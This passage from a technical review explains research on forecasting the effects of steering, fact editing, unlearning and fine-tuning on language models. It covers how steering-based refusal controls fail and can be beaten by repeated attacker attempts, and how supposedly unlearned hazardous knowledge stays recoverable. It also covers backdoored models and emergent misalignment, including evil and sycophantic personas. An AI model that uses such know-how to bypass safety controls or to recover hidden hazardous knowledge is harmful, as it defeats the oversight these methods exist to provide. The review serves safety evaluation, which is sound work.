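A second group of features measures how three of these quantities change from the first token to later ones. For example, one feature is the distance moved at the sixth token divided by the distance moved at the first. The third group contains only the length of the vector and the steering strength.

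A gradient-boosted tree classifier predicts the outcome from the features. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cosine exceeds 0.4. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 concepts and held out 30 others for testing. They also held out some prompts for the 120 training concepts.

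### How accurate the forecasts are

Fan and colleagues report accuracy as macro-F1. For each outcome, recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its forecasts of that outcome that are right. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. If 45 per cent of answers were under-steered, a classifier that always predicted under-steering would be right 45 per cent of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

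For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on known concepts and 0.69 to 0.72 on new ones. Classifier-based vectors were harder to predict, at 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.69. Fan and colleagues also retrained the predictor on each group of features alone, with these results for difference-of-means vectors across the three models:

| Features | Known concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
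| All three groups | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Geometry only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Change between tokens only | 0.69–0.70 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Vector length and strength only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |

The predictor in the last row uses no generated tokens, yet in Llama it scored 0.78 on known concepts, almost as high as the full predictor. This is probably because each concept has a single vector with its own length, so the trees can identify the concept from the length and learn which strengths suit it. This shortcut fails on new concepts, where the early tokens raise the score by 0.08 to 0.17. Geometry features alone did as well on new concepts as all the features combined, or slightly better.

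The simplest alternative to SteerBoost is a linear classifier that takes one steered activation as input. At its best position, the classifier roughly matched SteerBoost on known concepts but lost 9 to 13 points on new ones. The best position varied by model.

Over-steering was the easiest of the three outcomes to predict. SteerBoost identified 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered answers and 68 to 77 per cent of under-steered ones. It misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successful answers as under-steered, probably because steering that is barely strong enough looks much like steering that is slightly too weak.

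Recall alone doesn't reveal how far to trust a forecast of success. Here is an invented confusion matrix for 1,000 steered answers, with error rates chosen to fit the published ranges:

| Actual outcome | Forecast under-steered | Forecast successful | Forecast over-steered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-steered (450) | 324 | 99 | 27 | 72% |
| Successful (200) | 50 | 130 | 20 | 65% |
| Over-steered (350) | 14 | 21 | 315 | 90% |

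Macro-F1 is 0.75, between the published scores for known and new concepts. But only 130 of the 250 answers predicted to succeed actually do. When most attempts fail, mistaking even a modest share of the failures for successes can leave predictions of success correct only slightly more than half the time.

### Searching for a strength

Such a forecast can still save a lot of work if somebody checks it. Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to find a strength that works for each prompt-concept pair. SteerBoost forecasts the outcome at every strength from six tokens generated at that strength, then ranks the strengths by their predicted chance of success. The model writes full answers in that order, up to a limit, until the judge accepts one.

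With a limit of 20 full answers, this search achieved about 98 per cent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 per cent as many tokens. Much of that saving comes from stopping at the first success. Compared with simply trying strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success, SteerBoost needed about 40 per cent as many tokens. (These counts leave out the second, unsteered pass, which generates no tokens but still takes some computation.)

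The search can still work when forecasts are wrong because the judge tests every answer before accepting it. A false forecast of success wastes one answer. However, searching over many strengths gives the judge many chances to accept a bad answer by mistake, so some of the successes may be false.

### Entropy and the vocabulary of the vector

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, used the model's token probabilities instead of the geometry of its activations. Their first measure, the normalised branching factor, is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. At each step t, they take the probabilities p of the most likely tokens and calculate

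B_t = e^H, where H = −Σ p log p,

and then average B_t over the answer. H is the entropy. If four tokens each have a probability of 25 per cent, B_t is 4. If one has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, it is 1.18. A branching factor near 1 throughout an answer can be a sign that steering has trapped the model in repetition.

A high branching factor is ambiguous, because the model may be choosing among relevant words or among random ones. The second measure is meant to separate these cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

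KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Jafari and colleagues apply the logit lens to the unsteered activation, the steered activation and the vector itself, which gives three distributions, p, p̂ and q. Their measure is

KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q),

which is positive if steering moved the model towards the tokens that the vector promotes. Suppose there are two tokens and the vector's distribution is (0.8, 0.2). If steering changes the model's distribution from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5), the divergence falls from 0.83 to 0.22, and the measure is 0.61.

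Jafari and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B on nine concepts, including London, anger, weddings and conspiracy, with answers that continued the words "I think". Besides adding the steering vector to the activation, they tried rotating the activation towards it, which leaves the activation's length unchanged. In one pair of runs steering the 9B model towards Christianity, both methods gave almost the same branching factors, but rotation scored 0.22 and addition 0.11, and only rotation produced a clear shift in KL divergence. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often KL divergence distinguishes runs with similar branching factors.

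The main test used 1,152 combinations of model, concept, method and strength. A set of decision trees predicted a judge's concept score multiplied by its coherence score. The predictions explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 54 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. The result is less impressive when measured as error. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, predicting the average score every time would give a typical error of about 0.100, and the trees reduced it to 0.073.

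It's also hard to tell how much of this comes from the two measures. The trees received the steering strength too, and Fan and colleagues show that strength and vector length can predict much of the outcome on familiar concepts. Jafari and colleagues did not use any run for both training and testing, but they do not report a test on concepts that were entirely new to the predictor. The measurements also covered all 30 tokens of each answer, so the experiment shows that internal signals can partly replace a judge once the text exists, but not that they can predict text the model has yet to write.

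### Openings that mislead

A model sometimes starts to refuse and then gives a harmful answer, so a forecast that assumes the answer will continue as it began can be wrong. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 Coder 7B on harmful cybersecurity examples, then grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. The answers still went on to harmful content for 52 of the 68 requests where this probability was 0.6 to 0.9, and for 22 of the 32 where it was above 0.9.

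When Tian and colleagues steered the original model away from refusal, refusal openings became less likely and harmful compliance on 30 requests rose from about 10 to 63 per cent. The loss of a refusal opening is therefore a warning sign. But a refusal opening is only weak evidence that the model will go on to refuse, at least in a model that someone has fine-tuned to be harmful. SteerBoost uses activations from several layers and might detect when a model is about to abandon a refusal, but Fan and colleagues did not test it on refusals.

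An answer can also start badly and recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it with a vector for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and went on to explain probability, although the vector was still active. The judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

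Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of its steered answers, compared with under 1 per cent for the four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Prompting it to get back on track if it went off topic raised this to 14.8 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts and could not tell whether size or training explains the difference. Still, Fan and colleagues' models had at most 3 billion parameters, so early forecasting may be harder in larger models than their results suggest.

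### What these error rates mean for a safety control

Suppose a developer uses steering to make a model refuse harmful requests, and the steering fails on 5 per cent of them. The developer runs an early forecast on every answer, and sends those forecast to be under-steered for a full check. Assume the error rates from the invented matrix: the forecast catches 72 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 25 per cent of successes. Out of 10,000 harmful requests:

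| | Flagged for a full check | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering failed | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| Steering worked | 2,375 | 7,125 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,735 | 7,265 | 10,000 |

If the full check is perfect, harmful compliance falls from 5 to 1.4 per cent, and the developer has to check only 27 per cent of the answers. But a control meant to fail no more than once in 1,000 requests would have to catch 98 per cent of the failures instead of 72 per cent. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 51 per cent.

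The developer could catch more failures by flagging answers at a lower predicted risk, but would then have to check more answers. The developer can't tell from macro-F1 how many more.

The forecast is even less useful for deciding whether the steering is good enough to deploy. It flags 27.4 per cent of answers when the failure rate is 5 per cent, and would flag 25.5 per cent if the failure rate were 1 per cent. A fivefold difference in the failure rate therefore changes the flagged share by only about 2 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate varied by 17 points across the models and vectors that Fan and colleagues tested.

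Some methods attach a guarantee to their forecasts, though not the one this developer needs. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, estimate after each token the probability V that the finished answer will be safe, and block any token that takes V below a threshold c. If the unfiltered model answers each prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

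c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this is 4.8 per cent. The formula requires exact values of V, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on held-out safe answers when they have only estimates. The guarantee limits only needless interventions. They also prove that, with exact values, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe answer to any prompt, so here that chance stays at 90 per cent or more. But they do not guarantee how many of the remaining unsafe answers the filter will prevent.

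Hedström and colleagues steer only if a trial on labelled examples shows a clear improvement, and otherwise leave the model alone. With K candidate settings, N examples and an accepted error probability δ, the measured gain must exceed

√(log(2K/δ) / 2N).

With 10 settings, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the method accepts a change only if the gain is more than 6.2 percentage points. A control that already works 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the method would never accept a change to it. Confirming a gain of 1 point would take about 38,000 labelled examples. The guarantee also covers only average performance on tasks with known right answers, not the result of any single request.

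All these predictors need labelled outcomes to learn from. Fan and colleagues spent about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors building their dataset for each combination of model and vector type. Labelled failures are especially hard to collect for a good safety control because it rarely fails. If the control fails once in 1,000 requests, collecting 1,000 failures takes about a million answers.

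## Whether locating a mechanism predicts the effect of editing it

A predictor trained on past outcomes needs thousands of labelled answers. Researchers might not need them if they knew which part of a model produces a behaviour, because they could expect the behaviour to change when they edit that part but not when they edit others. Researchers have tested this idea most directly by editing facts a model has learned, since it is easy to check whether the edited model gives the new answer.

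### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a way of finding where a model carries a fact while it answers a question. It compares three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer recognises the subject. The probability fell to 0.001.
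3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, replace the activations with the saved ones. Let the later layers run as usual.

If the probability recovers, the restored activations carried information about the answer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_normal − p_noised)

If step 3 raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer maps where the model carries the fact. Averaged over many facts, the effect for MLP layers is largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

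### ROME

Meng and colleagues, who introduced this form of causal tracing in 2022, used the averaged map to decide where their editing method, ROME, should change the weights. ROME follows the locate-then-edit recipe, changing one weight matrix W in an MLP layer so that the activation k, which identifies the subject, produces a new output m instead of Wk. It does this by adding a simple correction:

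W′ = W + (m − Wk)uᵀ, with u·k = 1

The edited matrix then gives W′k = Wk + (m − Wk) = m, as intended. For any other activation k′, the output shifts by u·k′ times the correction (m − Wk). ROME therefore uses statistics from many other subjects to choose a u for which u·k′ is usually small. If u·k′ is 0.02 for an unrelated subject, the edit adds 2 per cent of the correction to its output.

### Tracing did not predict which edits worked

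Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts for which it already gave the right answer. They used ROME at each of nine layers to try to replace the true answer with a false one. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 would score 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

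Edits at a given layer generally did not work better for the facts that tracing located there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

On its own, this test is weaker than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from edits failing at the last layer.

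Hase and colleagues also ran a broader and more convincing test, combining four editing methods with five tasks, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident in it. Layer choice explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success on average. Although much of the variance remained unexplained, adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

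The strongest evidence for tracing came from fact forcing, a task designed to resemble it. The edit had to make the model give the right answer even when noise hid the subject. When the edits used fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically clear, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

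The findings held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and with another method of locating facts. All the tests used short English statements of fact rather than safety behaviours.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the model's score for "Paris", and nothing to its score for "Rome". Tracing would identify the middle layer as the most important. But if an edit made the last of the three also add 8 to "Rome", the model would answer "Rome", by 8 to 6, even though that layer contributed little to the original answer.

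Real layers also transform what earlier layers pass on, so the place where information enters should matter. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that it matters so little, and leave the override hypothesis for others to test. It may matter little partly because models store facts redundantly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could understand how the model recalls it and still have no single place to edit.

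The location can also depend on the wording of the question. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. Someone who edits only one layer has to use the same layer for every wording.

Tracing may do better at choosing a layer for a whole model than for a single fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, and edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested. A developer would have to try edits at many layers to learn which of the two a new model resembles, and those trials would already show where edits work.

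The same problem arises in reverse when researchers cite a successful edit as proof that they have found a mechanism. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca 7B. From the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention layers), they selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding them at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

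Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads could change. They also trained edits at 24 single heads chosen at random. At five of these heads, the edit worked as well as full fine-tuning, although none of the five had distinguished truthful answers well.

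Location therefore predicted the effect of a simple vector but not of an optimised edit. Wang and Veitch suggest this is because the simple vector and the choice of heads come from the same activations. A head that separates the examples poorly also yields a noisy vector, which steers badly regardless of where the behaviour arises.

### Whether well-aimed edits last longer

The main reply to these negative results is that Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the model's answer, not whether the change lasted. If an edit only overrides a fact, the original information is still in the model, and the old answer may return in another format or after more training. An edit to the components that supply the fact should be harder to undo.

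In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that the robustness of edits and unlearning differed greatly depending on how they had located the components to train. Training the components that carry out a particular mechanism of factual recall gave more robust results than training components chosen, as in causal tracing, for their effect on the output. In an earlier version, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, unlearning targeted at such mechanisms had fewer side effects than untargeted unlearning and held up better when the question format changed and when the model was retrained on the facts.

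Both sets of results can be right, because editing almost any layer may be enough to change an answer, while removing the knowledge behind it may require editing particular layers. To test this directly, researchers could edit the same facts at traced and untraced layers, match the edits for immediate success, and compare how many survive.

An edit can also fail by being too narrow. Suppose someone edits a model to place a company's headquarters in Rome instead of Paris. The model may answer Rome when asked for the city but still answer France when asked for the country. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, find that this kind of failure is common and that multi-step reasoning relies on components beyond those that recall the fact. They propose editing the circuit, the connected set of components that does the reasoning. *The Anatomy of an Edit* instead compares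 successful edits with failed ones and finds that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer. That finding could improve later editing methods, but the comparison explains an edit only after someone has made it.

Predicting when a localised edit is worthwhile has proved difficult. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used supervisors' corrections of AI agents to locate the computations behind the agents' mistakes, then compared editing those computations with training the agent to imitate the corrections. The researchers wrote down their predictions before running experiments on five model families. The results refuted two of their rules, and none of the low-compute measurements they tried predicted before training which method would work better. In one case, changing only the random seed for training the same model changed the outcome.

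### The predict/control discrepancy

The gap between finding a fact and changing it has a counterpart in activation steering. Wattenberg and Viégas named it the predict/control discrepancy in 2024: the features that best predict a behaviour are often not the ones that best control it. (The input and output features of sparse autoencoders are one example.)

An activation with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a behaviour adds b to the first number and unrelated noise adds n to both, which gives (b + n, n). Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly b, so the direction (1, −1) detects the behaviour perfectly. But if the later layers respond only to the sum of the two numbers, adding (1, −1) has no effect. The direction (1, 0), which is the difference of means, is a worse detector because it includes the noise, but adding it changes the output.

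Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared interpretability methods by how well each could edit a model's behaviour. They tested sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, the tuned lens and linear probes (classifiers trained on activations), with steering vectors and prompting as baselines. For the lenses and autoencoders, they translated an activation into readable features, made the chosen feature the largest, and translated the result back into an activation. The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The main test used 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, and ten harmless topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco.

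The lenses were generally better than probes and autoencoders at introducing a topic. Bhalla and colleagues think that probes learn accidental correlations and that many autoencoder features have the wrong labels. However, every topic was a word or short phrase, which favours the lenses because each lens feature is a token. Success also varied between features and models, and edits strong enough to work often made the text less coherent. Prompting gave a better balance of success and coherence, as it did in AxBench.

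These tests were deliberately easy, and editing worked less well in a recent safety example. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from questions Anthropic had used to catch models with backdoors. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone checking a suspicious model would not know the trigger.

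Individual neurons show the same gap between detection and control. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so it works like a steering vector that the model applies in certain contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tested whether such neurons are useful for safety work in open-weight models. Neither the neurons nor their vectors needed further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, an automated description of it, and a reading of what its vector contributes to the output.

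The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. A developer who ranked the tools by detection alone would have undervalued neurons for steering.

A feature's downstream connections may predict the effect of editing it better than the inputs that activate it do. In a 2026 experiment from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, only one feature in each group of three to five similar-looking ones steered the answer to a given prompt, and the features' downstream connections helped identify it.

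*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* identified about 5 per cent of neurons in several models as safety neurons, which matter for refusing harmful requests. Changing only their activations was enough to restore safe behaviour, so they are a good place to intervene. But by Wang and Veitch's standard, claiming that safety resides in those neurons would also require showing that the best possible edit to other neurons does worse.

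### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Overriding a fact may be enough to correct an error, but unlearning is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge altogether. Developers usually judge unlearning by two scores. Accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, should fall to about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, should stay the same.

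A low WMDP score does not show whether a method removed knowledge or only suppressed it. In the "Paris" example, a method could delete the three contributions of 1, 4 and 1, or leave them in place and subtract 6 somewhere else. Either way, the score for "Paris" becomes zero. The model would have to learn the fact again after a deletion, but if the method only subtracted 6, the answer returns as soon as anything weakens the subtraction.

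Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, they looked at the probabilities that 23 such models gave to the text of each answer, rather than the letter each model chose. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

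Some methods seemed to work like a backdoor, disrupting the model's processing whenever the text concerned cybersecurity. Others suppressed the answer near the output, after it had formed. The other nine models did not necessarily forget more, because a method that disrupts processing thoroughly enough could also prevent this test from detecting the answer.

The backdoor-like mechanism would also explain a side effect described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field. Words from the forgotten material can act as triggers that worsen a model's answers to harmless questions containing them. The survey also reports the conclusion of Łucki and colleagues (2024) that the unlearning methods of the time were about as fragile as safety fine-tuning, since both mainly obscured knowledge. (It mentions sharpness-aware training as a possible way to make unlearning more durable.)

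### Testing whether unlearning lasts

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured how much the usual score leaves out. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B, then tested each model in the ordinary way and under several kinds of adversarial pressure, keeping the highest score. They also wrote 100 safe questions in each field on topics close to the hazardous ones. These are the biology results for Llama:

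| Method | Hazardous questions, ordinary test | Hazardous questions, hardest test | General knowledge | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not tested | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |

RMU and simNPO look equally successful on the ordinary test, but under pressure simNPO's score more than doubled while RMU's hardly changed. Keeping the highest of several scores exaggerates the rise a little, but it cannot explain a 32-point gap between two methods given the same tests.

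The ordinary score does not reliably predict even how the five methods rank on the hardest test. The rank correlation between the two is 0.1 for biology in Llama, 0.7 for cybersecurity in Llama and −0.8 for biology in Zephyr. With only five methods, each figure is very uncertain, but a developer could not rely on a score whose correlation with the hardest test changes sign between models.

RMU was durable in Llama, but it also badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The model lost a third of its score on general knowledge and did little better than guessing on safe biology questions. In Zephyr, RMU was again the most durable method for biology, at 36.4 per cent on the hardest test. General knowledge barely fell (from 58.7 to 57.6 per cent), but accuracy on nearby safe questions dropped from 98 to 47 per cent. A broad test like MMLU contains few questions close to the forgotten subject,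 so damage of this kind may barely change its score.

Other recent evaluations support this. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft Research study in which models could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when questioned differently. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery rates of up to 84.3 per cent, though this maximum is not typical. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) extends testing to conversations, because a model that first gets a hazardous question wrong may later correct itself. Among other things, it measures how often the model chooses the right answer once its first choice is no longer available.

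All of these tests require a finished model, so they measure durability rather than forecast it. The ranking test in Shone and Dunlap's study might forecast it with little compute, since a model that still ranks the right answers first has probably not lost the knowledge. Researchers could check this by running the ranking test and the adversarial tests on the same models and seeing whether the ranking results predict the adversarial results.

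### Putting knowledge in a known place

Developers don't need to find knowledge in a model if they decide during training where it will go. Anthropic (2026) trained a model on web text, code and scientific papers using a method called GRAM, which directs each of four sensitive subjects into its own module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as completely as never training on that subject, without reducing the model's general performance. Restoring the deleted knowledge with a small amount of further training was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the data.

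Here the location does predict the effect of deletion, because the training method confined the knowledge to that part of the network. But the method has to be part of the original training, so developers cannot use it to remove knowledge from a model they have already trained.

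## Predicting changes in behaviours that were not targeted

Ordinary training, unlike GRAM, does not keep behaviours in separate parts of the network, so an intervention on one of them usually changes others.

### Why pushing along one direction moves others

One reason an intervention can change behaviours it did not target is that directions overlap. If directions v and w both have length 1, adding αv to an activation raises its component along w by α times the cosine between them. With α = 5 and a cosine of 0.3, the rise is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A cosine of 0.3 is large for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

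The cosine between v and w is the same whichever one is pushed, so pushing 5 along w also raises v by 1.5. But later layers mix directions too, and their effect need not be symmetric. Suppose v and w are perpendicular, and the later layers add 0.4 units of w for every unit of v but subtract 0.3 units of v for every unit of w. Pushing 5 along v then raises w by 2, and pushing 5 along w lowers v by 1.5, although the cosine is zero and predicts no change in either case.

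Ong and colleagues found many such reversals when they mapped side effects among 67 behaviours. Among pairs in which steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Even the best variant of the cosine explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects.

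Their own forecast includes the later layers. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation a few layers after the intervention from the activation at the intervention. They also trained a linear probe r to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted side effect of v is then

r · (Wv).

The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, for vectors whose own side effects the forecaster had not seen:

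| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe applied directly to v | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe applied to Wv | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar tested vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

Modelling the later layers helps, but copying the results of earlier tests works better if somebody has run them.

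The forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time for the top tenth of side effects by predicted size, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine, which does not use W, got the sign right for about 66 to 75 per cent of its own largest predictions. The difference between the two methods was within sampling error in every model, so W may account for little of the improvement over guessing.

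The forecast was also poor at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most affected by a vector, 25 to 34 per cent were among the largest measured effects. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors gave a higher share, 42 to 54 per cent. Some behaviours, such as taking initiative and giving examples, seem to change whatever the target is, because much of steering's effect is on how much the model elaborates. On four core safety behaviours, the forecast's rank correlation was only 0.175 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.232 in Qwen2.5 7B.

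### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning has side effects on a model's character as well as its refusals. Training a model on a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues in the Anthropic Fellows Program proposed tracking such changes with persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for character traits. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

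The extraction is largely automatic. A language model takes a trait's name and a short description and writes five pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge discards answers that did not follow their prompt. The remaining answers are the two groups of examples used to compute the vector.

When the two models were fine-tuned on a range of flawed datasets, the shift in their activations along each vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly they then showed the corresponding trait. Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with that trait, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the correlation reflects a general worsening of behaviour rather than a change in one trait.

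Those correlations describe models that had already been fine-tuned. The forecast that is available beforehand is the projection difference:

projection difference = average of v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here y is the training answer to prompt x, y′ is the answer the unmodified model would give, and a is the average activation over an answer. If the training answers average (4, 3, 1) and the model's own answers average (2, 2, 1), the difference is (2, 1, 0). With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the result is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The model's own answers are subtracted because training on flattering examples changes a model little if it already flatters. Unlike the overlap score, this calculation does not need the weight change that training produces.

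A vector from the unmodified model is useful here only if fine-tuning uses directions that already exist in that model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that it does. Vectors extracted from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B could still steer four traits in the finished chat model.

### How well training data predicts a change in character

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how the trained model would change if a training example had more weight. The derivation ignores curvature and assumes that a change learned from one prompt carries over unchanged to every other prompt. Forecasts based on the projection difference should therefore be least reliable when the test questions are unlike the training data.

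Their experiments largely support this. They mixed flawed and sound examples in equal numbers, ranked them by several methods, removed the highest-ranked and retrained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For bad medical advice and objectionable opinions, the projection difference was better than standard influence functions at identifying the examples that made the model evil. For mistakes in school mathematics, it was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler version without the subtraction sometimes failed completely. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions.

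A persona vector also detects only the trait it was chosen to represent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona directions in Qwen3.6 27B to compare two ways of writing training text that implants false facts. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two kinds of text for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The dishonesty direction, which seems the more obvious one to check, separated them for four. The sycophancy result is ambiguous because the instructions for writing one kind of text required it to assert the claim without qualification. The vector may have detected that compliant tone instead of the misalignment that training on the text would cause.

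Specificity was also a problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). A reading taken from the original weights had a correlation of about 0.79 with how far fine-tuning on insecure code later moved the model on each test prompt. The correlation was no stronger after 375 training steps than after 20. But the reading for one dataset predicted the movement caused by another nearly as well, so it mostly measured how easily fine-tuning moves the model on each prompt rather than the effect of a particular dataset.

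*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of forecasting from training data, and it does not use activations. It fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 failure modes, including sycophancy and deception. To make a forecast, a language model first reads a sample of the training data and rates how coherently and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple regression then combines these ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how often the target model already shows it.

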